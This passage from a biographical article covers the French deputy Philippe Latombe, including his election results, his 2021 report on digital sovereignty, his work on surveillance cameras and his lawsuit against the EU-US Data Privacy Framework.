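# Philippe Latombe: Vendée deputy and advocate of digital sovereignty

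## From a Vendée bank to the National Assembly

Philippe Latombe (born in Paris on 21 April 1975) is a French politician who has sat in the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, since June 2017. He represents the first constituency of Vendée, a department on the Atlantic coast, and belongs to the Democratic Movement (MoDem), François Bayrou's centrist party, which is allied with President Emmanuel Macron. Before entering politics, he worked in business lending at a regional bank. In parliament he has worked mostly on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the European Union to control the data, software and infrastructure it depends on.

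He is now in his third term and sits with the MoDem group, Les Démocrates. In September 2026 he was still president of the special committee on the government's cybersecurity bill, which had been stalled since the previous year, according to La Lettre's *Le plan du député Latombe pour le projet de loi* (2026). He is also a member of the CNIL, France's independent data protection authority, and of the Assembly's Law Committee. His official Assemblée nationale profile listed him as a secretary of that committee in late 2025. He chaired a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence until it reported in July 2026. By the end of August he was asking for another inquiry, into the cyberattacks that had hit public bodies since January, according to *Cyberattaques contre l’État* (2026) by LCP, the parliamentary television channel.

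### Committees, presidents and rapporteurs

Much of Latombe's career has taken place in committees, whose French names are easy to confuse. The Law Committee is a permanent committee that covers constitutional law, legislation, justice and public administration. A special committee (*commission spéciale*) examines a single bill and is then dissolved. A fact-finding mission (*mission d'information*) is a temporary group of deputies who hold hearings on a subject and publish a report, but cannot force anyone to appear. A committee of inquiry (*commission d'enquête*) is also temporary, but it can summon witnesses and hear them under oath. The minutes of the Assemblée nationale show that when a four-member CNIL delegation appeared before one such committee, all four took the oath before any of them testified.

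Each of these bodies has a president, who chairs it, and a rapporteur, the deputy who writes the report and so has more influence over what it recommends. Latombe has done both jobs. In 2021 he was rapporteur of a fact-finding mission on digital sovereignty, with Jean-Luc Warsmann as president. *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (Warsmann and Latombe, 2021) contains the record of its hearings, which ran from 11 March to 9 June of that year. Latombe was president of the 2026 inquiry. In *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques*, the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain presented that investigation as work she had led. The 2021 report is therefore the better guide to Latombe's own opinions.

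### Digital sovereignty and the CNIL

A hospital that keeps its patients' records on an American company's servers depends on that company's prices and technical choices, and possibly on American law. People who speak of digital sovereignty have this sort of dependence in mind, though they do not all want the same remedy. In an interview for Souveraine Tech's *Nous ne sommes souverains ni technologiquement ni numériquement* (2022), Latombe complained that "sovereignty" is a badly overused word that everyone redefines to fit a personal ideology. He added that some people confuse it with *souverainisme*, the doctrine that the nation should keep its powers or take them back from bodies such as the EU.

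The Data Protection Act of 1978 created the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), and ministers cannot oppose its action. According to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025), its governing college reserves four of its 18 seats for members of parliament, two deputies and two senators. The other members are six representatives of the high courts, five qualified experts, two members of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, and one from the commission on access to administrative documents. Latombe first joined the college in 2022. He was a member again in April 2026, when he gave up the chair of his own inquiry for the hearing of the CNIL's president, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026).

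The CNIL protects personal data, which it defines broadly as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (CNIL, 2026). This includes names, number plates and voices. It also includes combinations of facts that are harmless separately but can identify someone together. For example, only one woman may live at a certain address, have been born on a certain day and belong to a certain association.

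### Fifteen years in a bank

Latombe's working life before 2017 is known mainly from his own writing. In the leaflet for his 2022 runoff, Latombe (2022) wrote that he had spent 15 years in charge of lending at a mutual bank in La Roche-sur-Yon, the chief town of Vendée. In his first-round leaflet a week earlier, Latombe (2022) specified that this work was financing for businesses. He said the job had taught him to appreciate the local economy, with its solid family firms and low unemployment. He also described problems that came with this success, such as the difficulty of finding certain skills or industrial premises nearby.

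In the declaration of interests he signed on 23 July 2024 for the authority that oversees transparency in French public life, Latombe named the bank as Crédit Agricole Atlantique Vendée, where he was a head of department. Neither leaflet names it, but the bank fits the leaflet's description because it is a regional mutual. Its *DPEF 2021* lists 380,506 member-owners, 74 local mutual societies and 171 branches.

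Latombe's declaration lists the post as running from January 2017 to August 2022, five years into his time as a deputy. He may have started before January 2017, because the form asks only about the recent past. He reported €26,000 net in 2017 and no pay in later years. French labour law allows an employee who enters parliament to suspend the contract, which would explain why the job continued on paper without a salary. If his 15 years at the bank ended with his election, he joined in about 2002, at 26 or 27.

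Less is certain about the years before that. According to biographical accounts, he studied at the universities of Rennes 1 and Nantes and worked for the audit and consulting firm Deloitte. Both are plausible. His declaration doesn't cover those years, so its omission of Deloitte is not evidence for or against his having worked there.

The declaration gives more detail about his union work. Latombe sat on the union council of SNECA, which represents managers at Crédit Agricole, and had an auditing role on the board of the Loire-Atlantique branch of CFE-CGC, the confederation for managerial and professional staff. He resigned on 24 June 2017, six days after winning his seat. Until 2019 he was also an unpaid employees' adviser and union advocate, appointed by the regional prefect. An employees' adviser accompanies workers to dismissal interviews at firms that have no staff representatives,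 and a union advocate can argue workers' cases before a labour tribunal without being a lawyer. He was also an unpaid elected delegate to the MSA, the social insurance fund for farming, and described his role there as checking the accounts.

### From the right to MoDem

Latombe's earlier politics were to the right of the party he now represents. In the 1995 presidential election, when he was about 20, he campaigned for Jacques Chirac, the Gaullist candidate. He first ran for office himself much later, in Loire-Atlantique, the department whose capital is Nantes, rather than in Vendée.

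In 2014 he stood for the Nantes city council on an independent right-wing list led by Sophie Van Goethem, which took 5.6% of the vote and did not reach the second round. The next spring he ran for the departmental council in the canton of Nantes-4 and received 5.1%. In the December 2015 regional election he was twelfth on Debout la France's Loire-Atlantique list, which Van Goethem also led. Debout la France is the party of Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, who wants France to take powers back from Brussels.

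That last candidacy contrasts with his decision in 2017 to join MoDem, one of the most pro-European parties in France. It also makes his later remark about people who confuse sovereignty with *souverainisme* more pointed, since he had stood for a party that advocated *souverainisme*. But the candidacy is weak evidence that he shared the party's programme, because he was only twelfth on a regional list and had followed the same local leader from one list to the next. By 2022 his leaflet combined "digital sovereignty" with a commitment to European progress.

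### Three elections

Each of France's 577 deputies represents one constituency and is elected in up to two rounds. A candidate wins in the first round with more than half the votes, provided those votes equal at least a quarter of registered voters. Otherwise, a runoff follows a week later, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The top two candidates qualify for the runoff automatically. Others qualify if their votes exceed 12.5% of registered voters, according to Wikiwand's *Results of the 2024 French legislative election in Vendée*. Low turnout makes this threshold much harder to reach because it is based on registered voters rather than votes cast.

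Latombe has needed a runoff every time.

| Year | Latombe, first round | Runoff opponent | Latombe, runoff | Opponent, runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22,581 (40.05%) | Alain Lebœuf, Les Républicains | 24,017 (54.41%) | 20,122 (45.59%) |
| 2022 | 16,624 (30.65%) | Lucie Etonno, Greens | 27,885 (56.73%) | 21,268 (43.27%) |
| 2024 | 23,136 (28.51%) | Simon-Pierre Paulin, Les Républicains (Rassemblement National alliance) | 48,477 (60.90%) | 31,121 (39.10%) |

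The seat he won in 2017 had been in centre-right hands since 1988. Jean-Luc Préel held it for 24 years, until Lebœuf took over in 2012. Préel was first elected for the UDF, the federation of centrist parties from which Bayrou later formed MoDem. So the constituency was not hostile to a centrist, but MoDem had very little support there on its own. Its candidate in 2012 got 1,736 votes, or 2.95%. Five years later Latombe got 13 times as many. Macron had just become president, and his new party, La République En Marche, supported Latombe. This probably explains most of the increase, since Latombe had only just joined MoDem and had made his earlier attempts in Nantes.

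Latombe effectively won that first contest in the opening round. Lebœuf gained 5,151 votes between the two rounds and Latombe only 1,436, but Lebœuf's final total was still lower than Latombe's first-round total. First-round turnout was low, at 52.6%, or 57,664 of 109,670 registered voters, according to *Nos résultats sur la Vendée* (2017), a table of results from Lutte ouvrière, a small far-left party. At that turnout, a third candidate would have needed about 24% of the valid votes to reach the second round, and the best placed had 9.3%.

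In 2022 Latombe's runoff opponent was Etonno, the candidate of NUPES, a left-wing alliance dominated by Jean-Luc Mélenchon's La France insoumise. Latombe used much of his runoff leaflet to warn against far-left control of the Assembly. The conservative and Rassemblement National (RN) candidates had been eliminated, so about 18,000 of their voters had to choose another candidate or abstain. Latombe gained 11,261 votes between the rounds and Etonno 8,162.

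The 2024 election followed Macron's dissolution of the Assembly on 9 June. Latombe campaigned as the sitting deputy, and his leaflet (Latombe, 2024) carried an endorsement from Laurent Hénart, president of the Radical Party, who called him the only natural and legitimate candidate of the centre right. This time he came second. Paulin, from the part of Les Républicains that had allied with the RN, led with 26,105 votes (32.17%). Etonno was third with 18,929, and Laurent Caillaud, the conservative candidate of 2022, was fourth with 10,607. A candidate of Debout la France, Latombe's party in 2015, got 1,436.

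Turnout had risen to 69.57%, which made it easier for a third candidate to qualify for the runoff. The threshold was 15,089 votes, or 12.5% of the 120,711 registered voters. Etonno passed it with 15.7% of the register, but Caillaud had only 8.8%. Qualified candidates still had to register for the second round by the Tuesday after the first. Only Latombe and Paulin appear in the runoff results, which means that Etonno stood down. Le Courrier de Guadeloupe's *Législatives : le barrage contre l’extrême droite prend forme* (2024), written with AFP, reported more than 210 withdrawals that week from the left and Macron's camp, including 127 on the left, all intended to deny the RN a majority. This national count cannot establish Etonno's own reasons, but her case fits the pattern.

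Latombe gained 25,341 votes between the rounds and Paulin gained 5,016. If the same people voted both times, and everyone who had chosen Latombe or Paulin did so again, these gains came from the 18,929 people who had voted for Etonno, the Green candidate, and the 12,985 who had voted for the three eliminated candidates. Even with all 12,985 of the latter, Latombe would have needed 12,356 of Etonno's voters, about 65%. That minimum assumes that Paulin's new votes all came from Etonno's supporters, which is hard to believe. If they came from supporters of the eliminated candidates instead, at least 17,372 of Etonno's voters, or 92%, must have moved to Latombe.

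The weak point is the assumption that the same people voted in both rounds. The number voting rose by only 279, from 83,977 to 84,256, but thousands could have voted in one round and stayed at home for the other. Blank and spoiled ballots also rose from 2,822 to 4,658, and the count doesn't show who cast them. Still, Latombe could have won by 17,356 votes without the left only if the totals hid a great many such changes. He very likely owes his third term to people who had voted for the opponent he warned against in 2022, and who chose him more because of Paulin's alliance with the RN than because of anything in his own programme.

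## How digital policy became his main subject

Latombe, whose years at the bank gave little sign of an interest in technology policy, came to the subject through the Law Committee. The committee's remit includes personal data, police powers and civil liberties, so its members see many of the bills on privacy and surveillance. He later became one of its four secretaries, who sit with the president and vice-presidents on the bureau, the small group that organises the committee's business. The parties share out these posts roughly in line with their strength in the Assembly. A secretary has a say in how the committee works but no special power over the text of a bill, so the post is better evidence of his standing among MoDem's deputies than of influence on legislation.

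His early work there was general. Latombe was the Assembly's rapporteur for a bill nicknamed "Balai" (French for "broom"), which Vincent Delahaye, a centrist senator from Essonne, had proposed to repeal obsolete laws. It became law in December 2019, and Delahaye praised Latombe's work in an endorsement that Latombe printed in his first-round leaflet of 2022.

In the same leaflet he described his bill on corporate social responsibility, which would penalise companies that advertise their virtue while breaking the law or business ethics, and would let their victims obtain compensation. He said the idea owed much to Vendée firms that already behaved well, and that eminent law professors had approved the text. In June 2022 he was still asking for the Assembly to debate it.

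Meanwhile he had joined two groups dating from 2018 that were closer to his later subject. One dealt with constitutional rights and freedoms in the digital era. IAPP's *Philippe Latombe*, a speaker profile from an association of privacy professionals, credits him with an active part in it. The other was a fact-finding mission on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in which many computers keep a shared record of transactions. Many deputies join such groups without becoming specialists. He first took a leading role in digital policy in 2020, and in 2023 he was planning a Digital Charter for France and for Europe, according to a conference notice, *Philippe Latombe, Member of French Parliament*.

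### The mission on digital sovereignty

MoDem's group requested and obtained the fact-finding mission. It had 25 members, and its president, Warsmann, had chaired the Law Committee from 2007 to 2012. According to the second volume of Warsmann and Latombe's report, they began on 1 October 2020 by meeting Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner for innovation and research. A week later Warsmann was late, and Latombe offered to act as both president and rapporteur until he arrived, according to the minutes in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thomas Courbe*. The mission held 83 hearings lasting a total of 104 hours.

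On 29 June 2021 the members authorised publication of the result as report no. 4299. Their vote did not commit them to its contents, and Latombe wrote throughout as "your rapporteur". He made 66 proposals and marked 30 as key.

Witnesses defined digital sovereignty in so many ways that Latombe made this the first of seven findings in March 2021. He responded by combining two officials' definitions. Nadi Bou Hanna, who ran the state's digital directorate, had told the mission that a public body must be free to choose its technology, and therefore its dependencies, must keep enough expertise in-house to judge those choices, and must be able to reverse them by changing supplier. Thomas Courbe, the economy ministry's director general for enterprise, had defined sovereignty as the ability to set rules for digital technology and control its effects, together with autonomy in the main technologies.

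This is a fairly modest idea of sovereignty. Warsmann and Latombe treat absolute autonomy as impossible and aim to reduce dependence, relying on the EU for the necessary scale. By Bou Hanna's definition, a ministry could buy American software and remain sovereign if it understood the choice and could stop using the software.

Latombe's diagnosis was harsher. He saw an "evident absence" of digital sovereignty in France and Europe, and called Europe a "digital dwarf". China supplied 98% of the EU's heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronic equipment. Lenovo, HP and Dell together had 63% of the world market for personal computers in 2020, and Google and Apple shared the market for phone operating systems. Cédric O, then the junior minister for digital affairs, told the mission that European companies invested no more than €4 billion a year in artificial intelligence and cloud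 computing combined, while American investment in AI alone was $40 billion. Latombe partly blamed Europe itself for its fragmented market, shortage of large-scale finance and long habit of putting competition policy ahead of industrial policy.

### Public purchasing and the cloud

French public bodies spent €87.5 billion on contracts in 2019, and Latombe wanted them to favour French or European technology companies. EU law rules out a general preference for national firms. Companies from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, including the United States, are also entitled to equal treatment.

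He therefore started with the exceptions that already existed. Defence buyers can mark a sensitive contract "Spécial France" and admit only French companies. Any buyer can split a large contract into lots that suit smaller local firms. Under a trial due to end in December 2021, buyers could also buy innovative products worth less than €100,000 without a competitive tender. By 1 January 2021 they had declared only 174 such contracts, worth €11 million in total, mainly because they were unsure what counted as innovative. Their uncertainty supports his argument that the state needed to train its buyers as well as change the law, and the low take-up suggests that the exceptions would do little to advance his aims.

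His larger remedy was a European version of the American Small Business Act of 1953, which reserves some public contracts for smaller firms. He admitted this would be hard to achieve soon. The member states would have to agree to rewrite EU procurement law, France was fairly isolated on the subject, and the WTO would have to negotiate an exemption.

Cloud hosting, in which a customer rents storage and computing power on another company's machines, raised a different legal problem. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider within their jurisdiction to hand over data even when it is stored in Europe. Representatives of Google and Amazon told the mission that the Act applied to their companies but that requests were extremely rare. IBM's representatives said their French company was not subject to it.

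Storing data in Europe is not enough to protect it if the host is subject to American law. Latombe proposed that security certificates for hosts require immunity from non-European law. The main certificate was SecNumCloud, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards. He also wanted public contracts to require that data stay in Europe, with criminal penalties for cloud executives who broke the rule.

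He was wary of Gaia-X, a Franco-German initiative meant to help customers move between cloud services. Only European companies could sit on its board, but American ones had an overwhelming majority on its technical committees, and he feared they would choose standards that suited their own products.

### The dispute over health data

The Health Data Hub, a public body created in 2019 to give researchers access to French medical data, used Microsoft's cloud. Several officials defended this choice before the mission, and their arguments also counted against Latombe's approach. Stéphanie Combes, the Hub's director, said that she had first considered French providers linked to public statistics and had turned to American companies only after finding that the French ones could not meet her specification. Cédric O said that officials had consulted 19 companies and that only Microsoft met the technical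 criteria in early 2019. Dominique Pon, who was responsible for digital health at the ministry, said that a sovereign cloud was impossible because ministers wanted a very secure platform very quickly.

Latombe replied that the Hub's builders had ignored existing systems that could have served as models, and had gone against the advice of the project's other designers. He said they had made no plan at the outset for leaving Microsoft and intended to stay with it despite ministers' promises. He also rejected the argument from urgency, writing that a political timetable could not justify choosing an American supplier when a sufficiently competitive French or European one existed.

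The officials disputed whether an adequate European service existed, and Latombe's answer on this point is poorly supported. He wrote that nothing in the hearings showed the European services to be too weak, although several of his witnesses had told him they were. His complaint that there was no exit plan is much stronger, because it would hold even if Microsoft had been the best choice in 2019. It also follows from Bou Hanna's definition of sovereignty, though Bou Hanna defended the use of Microsoft.

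The courts had already given Latombe some support. In October 2020 a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the Hub's work but accepted that American authorities might obtain its data. The government committed to moving the Hub to a French or European host within two years.

### Free software

Free software is software whose code anyone may inspect, modify and reuse. A 2016 law required public administrations to encourage it. Latombe wanted to make it compulsory, with proprietary products as the exception. April, an association that promotes free software, welcomed the idea and invited him onto its radio programme that September (Gonnu, 2021, *Rapport Latombe*).

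A companion proposal would have required administrations to use French digital products whenever they performed satisfactorily. The two rules can conflict, since a French product may be proprietary and a good free program may be foreign. Latombe did not say which rule should prevail.

The performance condition addresses an objection that Jean-Michel Mis, a vice-president of the mission, had raised in March. Mis supported using public contracts to help French technology firms, but warned that sovereignty was not meant to protect companies whose products lagged behind the best available. Yet the condition would probably have let the Health Data Hub choose Microsoft, because the hub's managers had already judged the French alternatives inadequate. Its effect would depend largely on who decided whether a product was satisfactory.

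### What the government took up

The report's effect is hard to judge because the government had announced its own cloud strategy on 17 May 2021, six weeks before the report. The strategy included a "trusted cloud" label for services that met the SecNumCloud standard, ran on infrastructure in Europe and belonged to European owners. Latombe welcomed it. In March 2022 ANSSI added protection against non-European law to SecNumCloud, much as he had proposed, but the government's strategy was already moving toward such protection.

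The same caution applies to the CNIL. Latombe had called for simpler penalties in minor cases after the authority explained that its procedures limited it to about 50 formal notices and a dozen sanctions panel decisions a year. Parliament created a simplified procedure in January 2022, but a government bill dealing with the question was already under examination when he published his report.

He continued to press the government in December 2021 with a written question to the economy minister. In *Stratégie de défense de l'écosystème Cloud* (Latombe, 2021), he praised the government's strategy but argued that it neglected software. If French data centres ran on American programs, he wrote, the American owners could change the licence terms and French operators would struggle to refuse. He complained that the state railway company, SNCF, was entrusting its applications and data to Amazon and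 other non-European hosts, and that Orange, which is partly state-owned, was selling Amazon's cloud services. He asked how the government would support European cloud software and what it was asking of the companies in which it had a blocking minority.

The government answered the first point in detail the following February. It listed €667 million of state funding for its cloud strategy, including €421 million to develop French services, with 23 projects already selected. It also planned to spend €300 million on French projects within a joint European programme. This was progress in financing supply, which is easier for a government than telling large companies what to buy. The government noted that only three companies, Oodrive, Outscale and OVHcloud, then had services with SecNumCloud approval. It did not reply about the companies it partly owned or address the risk from software licences.

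Other proposals fared worse. Latombe had asked for a digital ministry with its own administration, but in July 2022 the portfolio went to a minister delegate within the economy ministry. Administrations still had only to encourage the use of free software. Microsoft was still hosting the Health Data Hub when the two-year deadline for the platform passed.

Public purchasing also remained unsettled. A later Senate inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, made 67 recommendations for using it to strengthen economic and digital sovereignty. In *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) still found the management of digital sovereignty fragmented.

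### From parliament to the voters

Latombe's stated reasons for caring about digital policy are more about France than about himself. In his introduction to the 2021 report, he pointed to the pandemic, when people working remotely relied mostly on American tools and cyberattacks hit local authorities and hospitals. In an article for the cybersecurity forum CyberCercle (2022), he argued that public bodies that choose foreign suppliers later find it too complicated and expensive to leave, while French companies lose the business they need to grow. His past work as a business lender may explain his concern for companies' orders, but this is only a guess.

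His election leaflets give a better idea of the timing. In the first round of 2022, a year after the report, Latombe made five pledges, on health, local investment, business, security and the environment, and did not mention the mission. He touched on digital matters only in mentioning the cybercrime specialists joining each gendarmerie brigade and in calling for connected medical booths, which let patients consult a doctor remotely. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, endorsed him for his work on the economy and Vendée, although Latombe had sent him his question about the cloud six months earlier. Latombe mentioned digital sovereignty only in passing in his runoff leaflet a week later.

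By June 2024 Latombe was giving digital policy more emphasis. He still began with hospitals, gendarmes and the cost of living, but he put digital bills first when describing his work as a legislator. He called for stronger sovereignty and better protection of personal data, citing the massive data leak at France Travail, the public employment agency. He also mentioned serving as rapporteur of a mission on security cameras. His programme included shared cybersecurity services for small towns, small businesses and hospitals, and he promised to steer public contracts towards French companies.

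The sequence suggests that he built his specialism in parliament and only later offered it to voters as a reason to re-elect him. Leaflets are imperfect evidence, since candidates write about what they expect to win votes, which may not be what they spend most of their time on. The Assembly had also examined many digital bills between 2022 and 2024, so he had more to report, and the snap election left candidates little time to prepare anything beyond their existing record. Still, it is striking that his first leaflet of 2022 didn't mention the mission, since he had already spent nearly a year on it and published 66 proposals. In 2024 he also presented the subject differently, telling voters under the heading of security that stronger digital sovereignty would protect them from scams and data theft.

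## Surveillance, data protection and the lawsuit over transfers to the United States

Latombe's 2021 report was mainly about France's dependence on foreign companies. From the autumn of 2022 he also worked on how far the French police should use cameras and software to watch public places. He was more permissive about this than his lawsuit over American surveillance, begun a year later, might suggest.

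### The mission on security cameras

The Law Committee gave the subject to a fact-finding mission of two rapporteurs, Latombe and Philippe Gosselin of Les Républicains. In six months they held 47 hearings, heard more than 200 people and travelled to Israel. On 12 April 2023 they filed a report with 41 recommendations, which they hoped would lead to a bill.

Gosselin and Latombe (2023), in *Les enjeux de l'utilisation d'images de sécurité dans le domaine public*, described rules that had piled up since 1995, with a separate regime for each type of camera. Fixed cameras alone had eleven legal purposes, from preventing terrorism to catching people who dump rubbish. The rapporteurs wanted a clearer framework, the same retention periods for all types of footage, and proper evaluation of whether cameras reduce crime, which they admitted was hard to judge for lack of data. Their evidence of wide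 public support for cameras was also thin, since the poll they cited, with 83% in favour, was almost ten years old.

Their more contentious proposals concerned "augmented" cameras, which the CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) defines as video systems with AI software that analyses the images automatically. In July 2022 the CNIL had said that French law did not let public authorities use them to detect and prosecute offences. Gosselin and Latombe called this a regrettable legal gap. They proposed that parliament define the permitted uses in advance, treat the software as an aid to human decisions, and evaluate it before making any trial permanent.

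Facial recognition is more intrusive than software that only detects an event, such as a fire, because it identifies a person. French police already used it to search a national file of people linked to criminal cases, and the rapporteurs acknowledged that heavy use of this file was weakening the legal safeguards. They nevertheless recommended a legal framework for trials of facial recognition in very few situations. They also wanted to make the CNIL the main authority overseeing such systems, and to create a French or European equivalent of NIST, the American standards institute that tests facial-recognition software. Returning to an older concern of Latombe's, he and Gosselin warned that France might later depend on foreign software for its policing if it did not encourage French and European products.

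### The Olympic Games law

Parliament adopted the law for the 2024 Paris Olympics on the same day that Gosselin and Latombe filed their report. It authorised a trial of software that analyses images from fixed cameras and drones at large events, in the surrounding area and on public transport. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* explains that the software could alert staff in real time to predefined types of event that might indicate terrorism or a serious danger to people. These included abandoned objects and crowd surges. The law excluded facial recognition, so the two deputies wanted to go further than parliament had.

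Latombe was not the rapporteur for this bill, and in his recorded interventions on the trial he acted more as a careful lawyer than as a champion. In the Law Committee, according to the Assemblée nationale, he raised the legal status of the principle of fairness during a discussion of the data used to train the software. On 23 March 2023 Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy from La France insoumise, complained that the government had promised to evaluate an earlier trial of body-worn cameras, then delivered about ten pages without substance and extended the scheme anyway. The Assemblée nationale's minutes, *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), record that Latombe applauded.

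Many of the law's opponents shared Bernalicis's suspicion that the trial was only a step towards permanent use. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank, called it a "pseudo-experiment". Five associations, including La Quadrature du Net (2023) and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had warned deputies about the article during the debates and then contested it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. In June 2024 the national human rights commission, CNCDH (2024), argued that the trial was part of a move towards surveillance everywhere that had begun when the authorities legalised cameras in public places in 1995.

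Latombe and Gosselin had replied to this kind of criticism in their report. They wrote that citing only the risk to freedoms meant giving up tools that were not bad in themselves and could greatly help the police. They added that refusing to regulate was also a choice, because the technology would arrive anyway and the law would not be ready for it. This is a reasonable answer to people who want parliament to leave the subject alone, but opponents could reply that parliament might regulate by banning the software. The argument also does not address the CNCDH's concern that each authorisation makes the next easier. The mission's own proposal rather supports that concern, because it already looked ahead to facial recognition before the Olympic trial had begun.

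The trial ended on 31 March 2025. An official evaluation committee had found that the software's performance varied with the product, the setting and the type of event. In their own report, senators nonetheless favoured an extension. Parliament voted for one in a law on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the original bill. The government then included a new trial, to run until the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

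### A seat at the data protection authority

Latombe joined the CNIL's college in August 2022 as one of the two deputies who sit on it. The camera mission was due to hear the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, on 18 October, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis, présidente de la CNIL* (2022). Latombe was therefore due to question the head of an authority he had joined two months earlier, and he later recommended a larger role for it. Some overlap between the two roles is inevitable when deputies sit on a body that advises on bills.

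The dissolution of the National Assembly in June 2024 ended his terms as a deputy and as a member of the CNIL. He was re-elected and had rejoined the CNIL's college by mid-2025.

Meanwhile, deputies were arguing over whether to add business representatives to the CNIL's college. Supporters hoped this would make it more attentive to companies' difficulties. The obvious objection is that the CNIL investigates and fines companies. Other deputies said Latombe favoured the idea, but in April 2025 he tabled amendments to block or reduce the change.

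These facts do not establish that he changed his mind. His amendments are good evidence of what he wanted in April 2025, but the claim that he had supported the idea came from colleagues who stood to benefit from citing a CNIL member's support. He may have accepted that business needed a voice but disliked this way of providing it. His attempt to reduce the change does not mean that he accepted part of it, because deputies often table a milder amendment in case their first one fails.

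### The Data Privacy Framework

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by adopting an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects personal data well enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection des données* (2025) explains that companies can then send data there without further authorisation. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its rules need not be identical.

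The Commission has adopted three such decisions for the United States. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the first two in cases begun by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. It annulled Safe Harbor, adopted in 2000, in the 2015 judgment known as Schrems I. Nash (2025) writes in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that Safe Harbor had offered little more than companies' own promises and left American surveillance powers untouched. Its replacement, the Privacy Shield of 2016, added an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. In Schrems II (2020) the Court found that this official lacked independence and binding powers, and that American agencies still had disproportionate access to European data.

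President Joe Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate. His attorney general, the head of the justice department, created the Data Protection Review Court. A European who suspects American agencies of misusing personal data can complain to a national authority such as the CNIL, which forwards the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the office of the US director of national intelligence. The complainant can then ask the court to review the officer's decision. Based on these changes, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023.

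### Why Latombe sued in his own name

That September, Latombe asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the new decision. In October the court's president refused to suspend the framework while the case was pending.

Latombe sued as a private individual. The EU General Court's *Arrêt du Tribunal (dixième chambre élargie)* (2025) identifies him as a French citizen who says he uses online platforms that send his data to the United States. EU law lets individuals seek the annulment of an EU decision under strict conditions, but gives members of national parliaments no special right to do so. He also could not act for the CNIL, which must apply an adequacy decision until the EU courts annul it.

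Schrems had taken a longer route, starting with a complaint to the Irish data protection authority. The dispute then reached an Irish court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the adequacy decision was valid. In France the complaint would have gone to the CNIL, and Latombe sat on its college. By going directly to the EU courts, Latombe kept the CNIL out of his case and could hope for a faster answer, but he had to meet a two-month deadline and the strict conditions for individuals bringing cases there. Nash thought the result "narrow, rushed".

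His position still looks awkward, since a member of the CNIL was challenging a decision that the CNIL had to enforce. Lawyers who have criticised the case have instead focused mainly on his right to bring it and the quality of his arguments. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, mentions his seat at the CNIL but does not object to it. An objection would be stronger if he took part in CNIL decisions about transfers to the United States while his case was pending.

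### Is the review court independent?

At the hearing on 1 April 2025, Latombe dropped one of his five complaints, which concerned the languages of the decision. The General Court rejected the other four on 3 September 2025. The case was mainly about the review court and bulk collection, and the complaints about automated decisions and data security were secondary.

He argued that the review court depended on the executive and was not a real court. It re-examined the work of an officer attached to the intelligence services. The attorney general appointed its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is also part of the executive branch. The rules protected the judges from the attorney general's day-to-day supervision but did not rule out other kinds of supervision. The attorney general had also created the court by regulation, whereas the EU's Charter of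 Fundamental Rights requires a tribunal "previously established by law".

The General Court replied that the civil liberties officer's position did not matter, because the review court could replace the officer's decision with its own, and the intelligence agencies had to obey it. The review court's judges could not have worked for the executive in the two years before their appointment. The attorney general could remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, and neither he nor the agencies could improperly influence their work. The oversight board had five members, no more than three from one party. The General Court also held that it should assess whether the text founding the review court guaranteed independence, not whether a legislature had passed that text.

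The weakness of this answer is that a president can revoke the executive order behind the review court, even though the attorney general cannot take back the power delegated to it while the court exists. *EU-US Data Transfers*, the first reaction from Schrems's organisation noyb, made this objection. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that data protection groups also contrasted the ruling with the EU courts' strictness about judicial independence in Poland.

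The General Court noted that the Commission must monitor American law and can suspend the framework if the guarantees disappear. But this leaves the protection of Europeans to the institution that negotiated the framework and defended it against Latombe.

### Bulk collection without prior authorisation

Bulk collection means gathering large quantities of communications without filters such as a name or an account. American rules allow agencies to do this only outside the United States, where they may collect data on its way from Europe, and only when targeted collection cannot reasonably meet an approved intelligence need. Latombe also relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but the judges dismissed this argument because section 702 permits only targeted collection.

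Nobody disputed that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Latombe argued that this made the framework unlawful under Schrems II, in which the Court of Justice had criticised access to data in transit without any judicial supervision. But the General Court interpreted Schrems II as requiring, at a minimum, judicial review after the event, which the review court now provided.

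The General Court's main answer on bulk collection therefore depends on the review court being independent. Review after the event is also a weaker check in practice than prior authorisation, because it begins with a complaint from someone who suspects surveillance, while prior authorisation would apply to every operation.

Allioui argues persuasively that the ruling is less demanding than the Schrems judgments, partly because the judges relied on the European Court of Human Rights, which gives states more latitude over intelligence, and disregarded stricter rulings by the Court of Justice. Allioui's claim that the General Court weakened the test by writing of "substantial" equivalence is unconvincing, because the French text of Schrems II uses the same word.

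### Standing and the date of the law

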